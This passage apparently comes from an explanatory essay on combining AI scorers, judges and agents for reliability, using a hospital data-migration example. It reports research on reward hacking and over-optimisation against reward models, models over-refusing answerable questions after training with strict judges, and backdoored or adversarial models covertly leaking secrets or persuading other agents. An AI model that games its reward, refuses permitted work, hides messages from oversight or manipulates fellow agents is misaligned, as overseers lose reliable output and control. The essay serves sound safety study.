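Errors also fail to cancel over time when the harm is irreversible. If each migration has a 1% chance of permanently destroying records, a hospital group that carries out 100 migrations has a 63% chance of losing records at least once. Excellent results at the other hospitals cannot restore those records.

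### When a vote loses to its best member

A vote can also reduce accuracy. Suppose three models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models often outvote the best one. AdaBoost's formula for vote sizes would correct this by giving the best model more weight than the other two together, but then the combined answer is always the best model's answer.

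Correlated errors make the problem worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

The vote still did much better than a typical member. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and only four beat the vote. But if their errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with that average would have been right about 98% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since there were only three wrong options and few models failed on some questions.

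There were only five questions that all 15 models missed. One of these referred to a document that the models had not received and another was ambiguous, so those two reveal little about the models. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule can recover the panel's right answers. This is too strong, because they tested only a majority vote. A designer with some known answers could at least have found the best model and used it alone.

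That works only if the same model stays best. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) compared three models' marks for psychology assignments at three British universities with the official marks. The best model varied with the university and the measure of accuracy. A weighted mean performed about as well as the best model at each university, so it protected against choosing the wrong one. Both the simple and the weighted mean agreed more closely with the official marks than the median did, which is plausible when no component is badly wrong.

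None of the rules removed the error the models shared. The models gave work with official marks below 50 about 12 points too many and first-class work about 12 points too few. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They also agreed with each other most at the university where they agreed least with the human markers.

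### How many votes to require

A majority treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. A hospital that can lose its records by approving a bad plan should probably demand more votes. Suppose five scorers each approve a good plan with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.25, independently:

| Votes required | Good plans rejected | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% |
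| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% |

We can compare the rules by adding the share of good plans rejected to κ times the share of bad plans approved, where a lower total is better. The weight κ reflects how common bad plans are and how much harm approving one does. Requiring three votes is best if κ is 1, four if κ is 10, and all five if κ is 100.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied how error correlation changes this choice. Like Chen, they give each vote a hidden score that is partly common to all the agents. If the hidden scores in the example have a correlation of 0.5, all five scorers approve about 4% of bad plans instead of 0.1%. More scorers would not solve the problem. For agents that are each right with probability *p*, with a hidden correlation ρ, the error rate of an ever-larger majority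 approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, which is about the average that Li and Hai measured between open-weight models from different families, even an infinite committee is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that were checking factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They used half of the items to estimate the error rates and correlations and to set the threshold, which is the number of votes required. On the other half, they measured a scaled loss that counted both kinds of mistake. It averaged 60.25 for a majority vote and 52.50 when they chose the threshold based on the loss from each kind of mistake but assumed independent errors. Allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77.

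Most of the gain came from taking costs into account. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but added little further gain. The test items came from the same four collections as the items used for estimation, and κ ranged only from 0.25 to 4. The hospital's costs may be far more lopsided, and its plans will differ more from the ones it used to set the threshold.

Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Suppose the scorers approve good plans independently with probability 0.8, as before. A fifth of bad plans have a well-documented but useless backup that fools all five scorers, and each scorer independently approves 5% of the other bad plans. All five then approve 33% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, so unanimity is only 1.6 times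 as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. Exactly four approve 41% of good plans and about 0.002% of bad ones. A four-to-one vote is therefore excellent evidence that a plan is good, but a plan with unanimous approval still needs a restoration test. A rule that approves every plan with at least *k* votes cannot accept four-vote plans while holding back unanimous ones for testing.

### Declining to answer

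A composite does not have to produce an answer every time. The consensus sampling method that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which needs only some of the models to be safe, declines to answer when the models have too little in common. The designer chooses *s*, the number of the *k* models to count on as safe, and *R*, the maximum number of attempts. The procedure is then:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it generate an output.
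2. Calculate the probability with which each of the *k* models would have generated exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and accept the output with the resulting probability.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, decline to answer.

Suppose three models write a short conversion script and *s* is 2. If their probabilities of writing a particular script are 2%, 3% and 4%, the procedure accepts that script with probability 2.5/3, or 83%. Now suppose one model is unsafe and half the time writes a particular script with a hidden vulnerability, while the two safe models would each write that script once in a million times. The procedure then accepts it with a probability of about six in a million.

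The guarantee holds because, in any one round, an unsafe model cannot raise the chance of returning an output above the average for the safe models. The chance of generating a given output is the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the *s* smallest, which is at most the average for the safe models. Over *R* rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models, and applying the rule doesn't require a definition of "unsafe". If each of the two safe models produces unsafe scripts once in a million times and *R* is 10, the chance is at most one in 100,000. Picking a model at random would give an unsafe script at least one time in six.

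The guarantee is only as good as those *s* models. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many models. A model can still leak up to log₂(*R* + 1) bits of information per response through the choice of output. With *R* = 3 this is two bits, so leaking a 67-bit secret would take at least 34 responses.

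The method answers often only if the safe models overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by finding the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output, then adding these up. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of declining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ. This limit is 35% for 10 attempts and 1% for 44, but going from 10 to 44 attempts also raises the risk limit from 10 to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

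Overlap may be tiny for long texts, because two safe models can write equally good scripts that differ in every line. It is more likely for tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions. The hospital would probably have to restrict its models to a standard template for each script, and would need access to their output probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on image sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its image. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It declined to return any image 37% of the time with one attempt, and never with four. They make clear that this was an easy test, because both safe sources were the same image model and so overlapped perfectly, and the unsafe source put all its probability on its own image. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

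*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling declines too often, and that unsafe models can manipulate it by giving safe outputs a very low probability. It proposes a variant that never declines. After *R* rejections, the variant shortlists the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose *k* − *s* highest probabilities have the largest sum. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in experiments, and argues that the extra risk is negligible because *R* rejections in a row are very unlikely.

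That argument fails when overlap is low. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, all ten attempts fail 99% of the time, and the variant then returns an output that the original would have withheld. The highest probabilities may also come from the unsafe models. In an idealised version of the image test with four attempts, the original method would decline about 6% of the time. The variant would answer in those cases, and under its published rule it would return the image with the hidden number in more than half of them.

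Declining is safe only if the hospital has a working alternative. Before the migration starts, it can keep using the old software while staff write the missing script. Once it has moved some records, a refusal could leave doctors without complete allergy records, so the hospital should obtain and test every script before moving any records.

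## Test the composite under optimisation pressure

A hospital that tests its scorers on a few hundred ordinary plans learns how far off their average score usually is on such plans. The error will usually be larger on the plan with the highest average score out of a thousand, because selection favours overrated plans. Training a model to produce outputs that score highly has the same effect, often more strongly.

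The scorer that is more accurate on ordinary cases may not be the one that holds up better under optimisation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models against single AI judges on hard problems. The models learned to exploit the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

The first section split each scorer's error into a shared part and a private part. With the true value added, a score is

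score = true value + shared error + private error

Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 for true value, 0.5 for shared error and 1 for private error. The variances add, so one scorer's ratings have a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages about 4.86.

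On average, each part contributes to the top score in proportion to its variance. True value supplies 1/2.25 of it, or 2.16, and private error supplies the same amount. Shared error supplies the remaining 0.54. The chosen plan is therefore worth less than half its score. Averaging more scorers shrinks the private variance and changes the result:

| Scorers | Top score | True value | Shared error | Private error |
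|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 2.16 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 2.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 3.68 | 2.85 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

The ensemble helps, since 25 scorers find a plan worth 2.85, not far below the 3.24 that a perfect scorer would find. But the chosen plan's shared error also rises, because private error no longer determines which plan ranks first. Shared error makes up a fifth of the score's excess over the true value with one scorer and 86% with 25. More scorers of the same kind cannot remove it, and even an unlimited number would raise the true value only to 2.90. Halving the standard deviation of the shared error would raise it to 3.09 with the same 25 scorers.

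Afrin and Shihab prove a more general limit. If *v* is the variance of the mean's error and the system chooses the best of *K* options, then on average the chosen option's score exceeds its true value by at most

√(2*v* ln *K*)

apart from any constant offset. With 25 scorers *v* is 0.29, so the limit for 1,000 options is 2.0, while the actual average in the example is 0.83. The limit is loose because it makes no assumption about how errors relate to true value. It also grows slowly, by only 41% when the number of options goes from a thousand to a million. The true value of the choice falls short of the best available option by at most twice the limit.

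All this depends on very large errors being no more common than in a normal distribution. Knowing the variance is not enough to establish that.

### When shared errors are rare and large

Keep everything else the same, including the shared error's standard deviation of 0.5, but suppose that one plan in 400 now has a shared error of +10 and the others have none. The hospital's useless backup was an error of this kind. Among 1,000 plans, at least one will have the flaw 92% of the time, and the system will then choose a flawed plan. Using 25 scorers, the average true value of the choice is:

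| Plans searched | Normal shared error | Rare, large shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 2.21 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 2.85 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.39 | 1.9 |

Searching more plans always improves the result when the errors are normal. With the rare flaw, the result is best at roughly 70 plans and has lost more than half its value by 1,000. The ensemble helps little, since a single scorer would have reached 0.61.

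The partial recovery at 10,000 plans happens because about 25 of them are flawed, and the system can pick a good one from among those. This requires the flaw to be harmless in itself. If a flawed plan also loses the hospital's records, there is no recovery. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, with more search, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Further search with an imperfect scorer is therefore not always harmful.

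Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how selection is affected by heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an independent discrepancy, then ask whether the measure and the goal remain correlated among the highest-scoring options. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation fades very slowly and harder selection keeps improving the goal. If the goal has a fixed range and the discrepancy follows a power law, which has an especially heavy tail, the correlation turns negative and harder selection makes the outcome worse. If the goal has the heavier tail, selection stays useful, a case that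 *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as benign.

In the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting more narrowly than the top 14% of options can be harmful even when the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. Selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995, and by the same rough rule, picking the best of 1,000 would take 0.9999995. In the normal example, picking the best of 1,000 works well even though the mean of 25 scorers has a correlation of only 0.88 with true value. So the hospital cannot tell from a correlation measured on ordinary plans how many plans it can safely search.

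These calculations treat errors as independent of true value, which is often unrealistic. For example, a persuasive description of a useless backup raises a plan's scores by hiding a flaw that makes the plan worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for good and bad options, but has heavier tails for worse ones. Selecting harder for high scores can then lower the expected true value without limit.

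Even normally distributed scores can cause trouble if they vary more among bad options than among good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are either right or wrong. Right answers have the higher average score, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the wider spread, σ_w against σ_c. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly

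*n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

candidates. Suppose working scripts score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 8, and faulty scripts score 50 with a standard deviation of 14. The crossover comes at about 260 scripts. If averaging more scorers reduced the spread for faulty scripts from 14 to 13, it would move to about 3,000. Averaging can therefore allow a much longer search, provided that the extra spread comes from private errors.

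### What cautious rules can remove

One response is to give less credit to plans that the scorers disagree about. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested two such rules against the mean. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. With a multiple of 0.5, a plan with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 has a mean of 3, a variance of 4 and a final score of 1, so it would lose to a plan that all five scorers rate at 2.5.

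In the experiments, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each instruction, and five reward models chose among them. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, but with different random seeds. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, choosing by the mean score led to over-optimisation, but neither cautious rule did so at any search size tested. Ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 75% with the noisy labels and up to about 30% without label noise.

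These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The gold model that represented true quality also produced the training labels, so the reward models could not learn human raters' mistakes. Many of the remaining errors probably differed between reward models, and cautious rules can remove such errors but not ones that all the models share. If all five scorers give a bad plan a 7, the lowest score is 7, the variance is zero, and the plan keeps its full score.

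Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the ratings alone can reveal an error that all the scorers share. Five ratings of 90 look the same whether the plan is worth 90 or 60. Disagreement between scorers measures only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human ratings and looked at where shared errors come from. They pretrained five language models (trained them from scratch on general text), each with a different random seed. They then trained each one into five reward models, again varying the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, so they could compare panels whose five members shared one pretraining run with panels whose members each came from a different run.

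The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary examples. For the largest size on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model chose the best of many outputs, models from other pretraining runs rated the chosen outputs much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run rated them higher than those from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the first model's errors.

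Eisenstein and colleagues had panels and single reward models each choose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher 90% of the time for panels with different pretraining runs, 87.3% for panels with a shared run and 85.3% for single reward models. Different pretraining runs accounted for about 2.7 of the 4.7 percentage points gained over single models, although the runs differed only in their random seeds and in which part of the same text collection they used.

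Their results also give less support to cautious rules. The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and the minimum did worse than the alternatives. More cautious rules did slightly better only for small reward models on the summarisation task.

Afrin and Shihab reached a similar result with judges from several model families. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and a panel of five judges chose one answer per problem. At least one of the 32 answers was right for about 37% of the problems. The panel chose a right answer for 10% of them when it used the judges' mean score, and the best single judge did so for 7.5%. Using the minimum score, penalising disagreement and weighting judges by their error correlations each gave about 11%, too small an improvement to distinguish from chance.

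Larger panels helped modestly in this test. All five judges together made the right selection 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). In a separate test on other prompts, four judges had an effective number of only about 1.5 independent judges. With one of the two answer-writing models, going from one judge to four cut the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality by a third, but cut the loss compared with the best available answer by only a tenth. Adding judges can therefore make a panel overstate the quality of its choice much less without improving the choice much.

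### Training against a panel

Developers also use scorers as the target for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They usually add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known formula for the best trade-off between the two. If λ is the weight of the penalty, training multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to

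exp(score/λ)

If the scorers overrate an output by 1 point, its probability relative to other outputs is therefore exp(1/λ) times what its true quality would justify. That is a factor of about 7 if λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 if λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the harm from scoring errors can grow exponentially with their size and with 1/λ. They also prove that the harm disappears as a panel of scorers grows if the members' errors average out to zero, but not if the members share errors.

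Choosing the best of *n* outputs is gentler in one respect, because it makes no output more than *n* times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this method avoids the most severe collapse for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores that excludes power laws. Training with a KL penalty lacks this protection.

Training was the harder test in the experiments. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, cautious rules were enough to eliminate over-optimisation when choosing among 12,500 responses, but only reduced it during reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, and the trained model performed noticeably worse.

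Eisenstein and colleagues found that even panels of reward models from different pretraining runs shared several errors, which training then amplified. One was scoring a particular answer format too highly. Only about 8% of the human-rated answers used the format, but after training with the panel about half of the model's answers did. On other tasks, summaries doubled in length, or became so short and vague that they left out the facts. Every reward model in the panel rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models agreed because they extrapolated in the same way to outputs unlike any in their training data. Useful disagreement about familiar outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a panel will catch errors on unfamiliar ones.

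Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked whether a panel of different model families would do better. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. An evaluator read each solution and estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they trained on the true answers. When they trained for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions became formulaic and unconnected to the problems.

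Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards given by the model itself and three fixed models from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The model had found a style of wrong solution that most evaluators accepted.

This happened even though averaging logarithms gives extra weight to low probabilities. If three evaluators put the probability of a correct answer at 90% and a fourth puts it at 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 29%. The evaluators were all small models, so stronger ones might have withstood the optimisation for longer.

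Using a stronger evaluator helps only with mistakes that its instructions cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models in medicine and science with rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should contain. One AI judge checked answers against the rubric during training, and a panel of three stronger judges from different model families checked the results. Training with weak judges produced large gains that the panel did not confirm, and using stronger ones reduced this problem. But when a rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's.

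### What a jury of judges changed

A panel's shared errors can also make it too harsh. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer short factual questions or admit that they did not know. A model earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for admitting ignorance. At first the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models rarely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained models' answers.

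Before training, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, could name the capitals of 187 former states such as Yugoslavia. After training with one of the strict judges, it refused to name 98% of them, though it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. The training set included none of the 187 questions. It did include twelve other capitals of former states that the model could name, and the judge had rejected eleven of its correct answers.

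Yue and Vance confirmed that these few verdicts were the cause. They built a more lenient grader, set its verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else. Llama refused 5% of the capitals it could name when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all.

They then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges, also set to accept 35% of answers. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it ranked the right one higher 96% of the time for one model's answers and 90% for the other's. The individual judges did so 90% to 94% and 82% to 87% of the time, respectively.

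The jury nevertheless rejected eleven of the twelve answers in the first case and ten in the second. The trained models refused 85% of the former-state capitals they knew in the first case and 95% in the second. This was no better than training with single judges, which led to refusal rates of 53% to 82% and 89% to 98%, respectively. The vote could not remove the doubt because the judges shared it. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

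The loss was not visible in the usual summary figures. Models trained with strict judges refused about 25.5 questions per hundred that they could have answered, compared with about 26.6 for models trained with randomly strict graders. The judges changed which questions the models refused, and most of one category disappeared without affecting the total.

The jury's better accuracy might still be useful with a lower threshold. Yue and Vance calculated that the jury could accept more answers while rewarding no more wrong ones than a single judge did at a cut-off of 50%. It would have rejected only two or four of the twelve answers, against four to eight for single judges. They did not train a model this way. Their results also cover only short factual questions and fairly small models. On the one different task they tried, the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories.

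A grader with no judge did much better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and rewarded an answer only if at least 20 of the samples had agreed on it. If no answer reached that threshold, they rewarded admitting ignorance. After training, the models refused to name only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they knew. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the average score on new questions was within 0.2 points out of 100 of the average from training with an answer key. However, one overconfident combination scored 3.4 points worse, and finding a better threshold required some known answers. The method teaches a model to recognise its own uncertainty but, like any resampling, does not correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

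### Search less and test what the search selects

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer options or stop training earlier. In the example with a rare flaw, a hospital that stopped at 100 plans would get a plan worth 1.93 instead of 0.84. With normal errors, stopping there would get it a plan worth 0.64 less. To decide well whether to stop early, the hospital has to know how its scorers err on the plans they score highest.

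*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring this directly. The designer finds the true quality of a set of candidates and checks whether it still rises with score near the top of the ranking. If quality falls there, the designer limits the search, then tests the limit on cases not used to set it. Using only the distribution of scores is easier because it requires no known outcomes, but the designer cannot detect a shared error from scores alone.

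Data are also scarce at the top of the ranking. Among 300 plans with known outcomes, only three are in the top 1%, and there may well be none rated as highly as the best of 1,000. The hospital should therefore choose some of the plans it tests from the top of a long list.

Testing the selected plans can also make a long search worthwhile. Suppose the hospital drafts 1,000 plans, tries to restore the backup for each of the ten highest-scoring ones, and picks the highest-scoring plan that passes. In the rare-flaw example, the flawed plans would all be near the top, so the test would almost certainly catch them. The true value of the chosen plan would rise from 0.84 to about 3.2. Testing ten random plans would find a flawed one only 2.5% of the time.

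Tests help less when errors are normally distributed, because there is no single flaw to look for. If the hospital could measure the full true value of the ten highest-scoring plans and take the best, it would raise the result from 2.85 to about 3.2. But that might require ten trial migrations on a copy of the database.

A few reliable checks may also help a lot in training. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer to 10% of the training problems, accuracy no longer collapsed. When they showed it only 1% of the answers, accuracy declined slightly.

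The logarithm in the reward may be part of the reason. Raising an evaluator's estimate from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward, while a confident rejection at one in 100,000 subtracts about 11.5. One such rejection in a hundred problems could outweigh the gains on the others. A reward without such heavy penalties might need many more checked cases. Each mathematics problem also had one short answer that settled whether a solution was correct, which is rarely true of a migration plan.

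Afrin and Shihab show that using a stronger AI judge when there is no true answer can mislead in two ways. Any error the judge shares with the panel stays hidden, and any error of its own looks like an error shared by the whole panel. In a simulation where the variance of the panel's error was 0.625, comparing the panel with one noisy judge gave estimates of up to 1.63. Comparing it with two judges whose errors were independent gave 0.62.

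However, independent judges are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of which was in the panel. The rank correlation between their scores was only 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two models tended to rank answers in opposite orders. A numerical guarantee about the panel's error is even harder to obtain. Afrin and Shihab could certify nothing useful from 80 pairs of mathematics answers with known results, and they estimate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs.

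The hospital also has to repeat its tests if the planning program learns from the scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to adaptive searches, but only if the panel's errors on each new plan are no worse than before, given all the information the program already has. A program that learns which plans score well may start to produce plans unlike any in the original test. If it also receives the results of the restoration test, it may learn to produce backups that pass on the spare machine and fail elsewhere. The hospital should withhold the results of some tests from the program, and run those tests on the plans selected after the program has adapted.

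## Combine agents that act, plan and persuade

Unlike a scorer, which only rates plans, an agent can carry them out, read what other agents write and reply to them. A bad agent can therefore build a flaw into work that the others rely on, or persuade them to approve it.

Suppose the hospital divides its migration into ten decisions and gives each to a different agent. Each agent behaves badly 1% of the time, and one bad decision ruins the migration. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the failure rate for such a group in its textbook as 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A larger group made up of ten such groups fails more than half the time.

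Paul Christiano's plan for building capable AI starts by combining many fast, weak agents into a slower but stronger group, a step he calls *capability amplification*. A new agent is then trained to imitate the group, and copies of that agent are combined in the same way. Each round makes failure more likely, so in 2016 he proposed a second procedure, *reliability amplification*, to bring the failure rate back down.

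### Three agents and a vote

Christiano imagines drawing agents at random from a mixture. With probability 1 − ε the agent behaves well on every input, and with probability ε it is an adversary. The procedure is then:

1. Draw three agents.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Carry out the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

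As in triple redundancy, the probability that at least two of the three agents are bad is 3ε² − 2ε³, and Christiano does not try to handle those cases. The important case is a single bad agent, which happens with probability close to 3ε. Choosing a proposal at random would then pick the bad agent's a third of the time, so the group would fail about as often as one agent. Any improvement has to come from the good agents' ability to recognise good proposals.

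It is easy to work out how much of this ability they need. Suppose good agents always approve each other's proposals, the bad agent approves only its own, and it fools each good agent independently with probability *f*. If it fools neither, it loses. If it fools one, all three proposals tie with two approvals each. If it fools both, it wins outright. The bad proposal therefore wins with probability

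2*f*(1 − *f*)/3 + *f*²

With ε = 1%, this gives:

| Chance of fooling each good agent | Failure rate of the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.24% |
| 30% | 0.71% |
| 41% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 3.0% |

Agents that approve everything make the group three times as dangerous as a single agent. If the two good agents' errors are fully correlated, so that any argument that fools one also fools the other, the break-even point falls from 41% to 33%.

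With perfect recognition, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε², and a second round would take it from 0.03% to about one in four million. Christiano considered this the best case and thought it more likely that each round would divide the failure rate by some constant, as in the second row of the table, where it falls about fourfold.

A constant may be enough. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds 5 points of ability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while a round of reliability amplification costs 2 points and divides the failure rate by 4. One round of the former and two of the latter gain a point of ability and still reduce failures. If a reliability round cost 4 points, no mixture of rounds would improve both. In general, a suitable mixture exists if

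Δ′/log *R*′ > Δ/log *R*

where a capability round adds Δ′ to ability and multiplies failures by *R*′, and a reliability round subtracts Δ and divides failures by *R*. Christiano thought it quite plausible that this condition would hold, but far from certain.

### Whether discussion helps agents recognise good answers

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that discussion will supply this ability. In its model, an agent's belief behaves much like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent hears another agent's answer and adds a ball of that colour. If the other agent is also right 60% of the time, the expected share of right balls afterwards is

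0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. Debate may move a particular agent towards the truth or away from it, but it does not raise accuracy on average, so the benefit of a debate followed by a vote comes from the vote. Real agents' average beliefs also stayed nearly flat during debates.

The result changes if agents can tell good answers from bad ones. An agent that added two balls for a right answer and one for a wrong answer would raise its expected share to about 62% in a single step. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves accuracy when agents take account of one another's confidence, provided that confident agents are more often right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents whose training has made them better than chance at criticising answers.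 Hu and colleagues also prove that debate can beat a vote if at least one answer in the pool strongly supports the truth, a theorem that *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets beside the martingale result. These results fit Christiano's requirement, since discussion helps agents that already have some ability to judge but would mislead agents that find wrong answers more convincing.

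Agents also have to say what they think. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) model agents that see a majority disagreeing with them. Such an agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, and if it does so, it adopts that answer as its own with probability *a*. Otherwise it states its own view, and open disagreement leads agents to reconsider. Let γ be the net rate at which reconsidering moves them towards the right answer. A small correct minority then grows if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below

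γ/(γ + *a*)

If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the group can recover from a wrong majority as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models on puzzles in which each agent holds different clues. Agents told to answer honestly hid disagreement less, and their groups gained more from discussion. But models that reason at length before answering adopted the majority's view so readily that they never crossed the threshold, whatever their instructions. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to always state their own view helped only one model, so designers cannot rely on honesty instructions alone.

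### What ordinary redundancy does not have to handle

When three computers repeat a calculation, the working ones produce the same number, but agents may have many acceptable answers. Christiano's example has 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent picking at random. If agents with good answers cannot recognise one another's answers as good, a vote cannot single out the bad answer or lower the failure rate below 1%. The hospital's agents would have to negotiate a single conversion script, whereas MAKER could count identical moves in a puzzle.

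Unlike redundant computers, agents can also try to persuade each other. Christiano's scheme assumes that all the agents have roughly equal abilities, because one malicious superintelligence could easily win over two well-meaning people. Even if it could not get its own proposal accepted, it could steer them towards whichever of their two proposals had a flaw that neither had noticed. With three agents, the chance that at least one is bad is about 3ε, so a much abler adversary could make the group less safe than a single agent.

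Experiments support this worry, although none has involved such a large gap in ability. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make the final decision after hearing from others. Its accuracy fell as its opponents became more numerous, became more capable or argued at greater length.

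Groups that decide jointly can have the opposite problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss each problem for four rounds and then vote. On standard AI benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when told which member was the expert. They tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and larger teams did worse. Compromising also kept an agent told to lower the team's performance from doing much damage. But that agent was no more expert than the others, so the experiment does not show that compromise would limit the damage from a more capable one.

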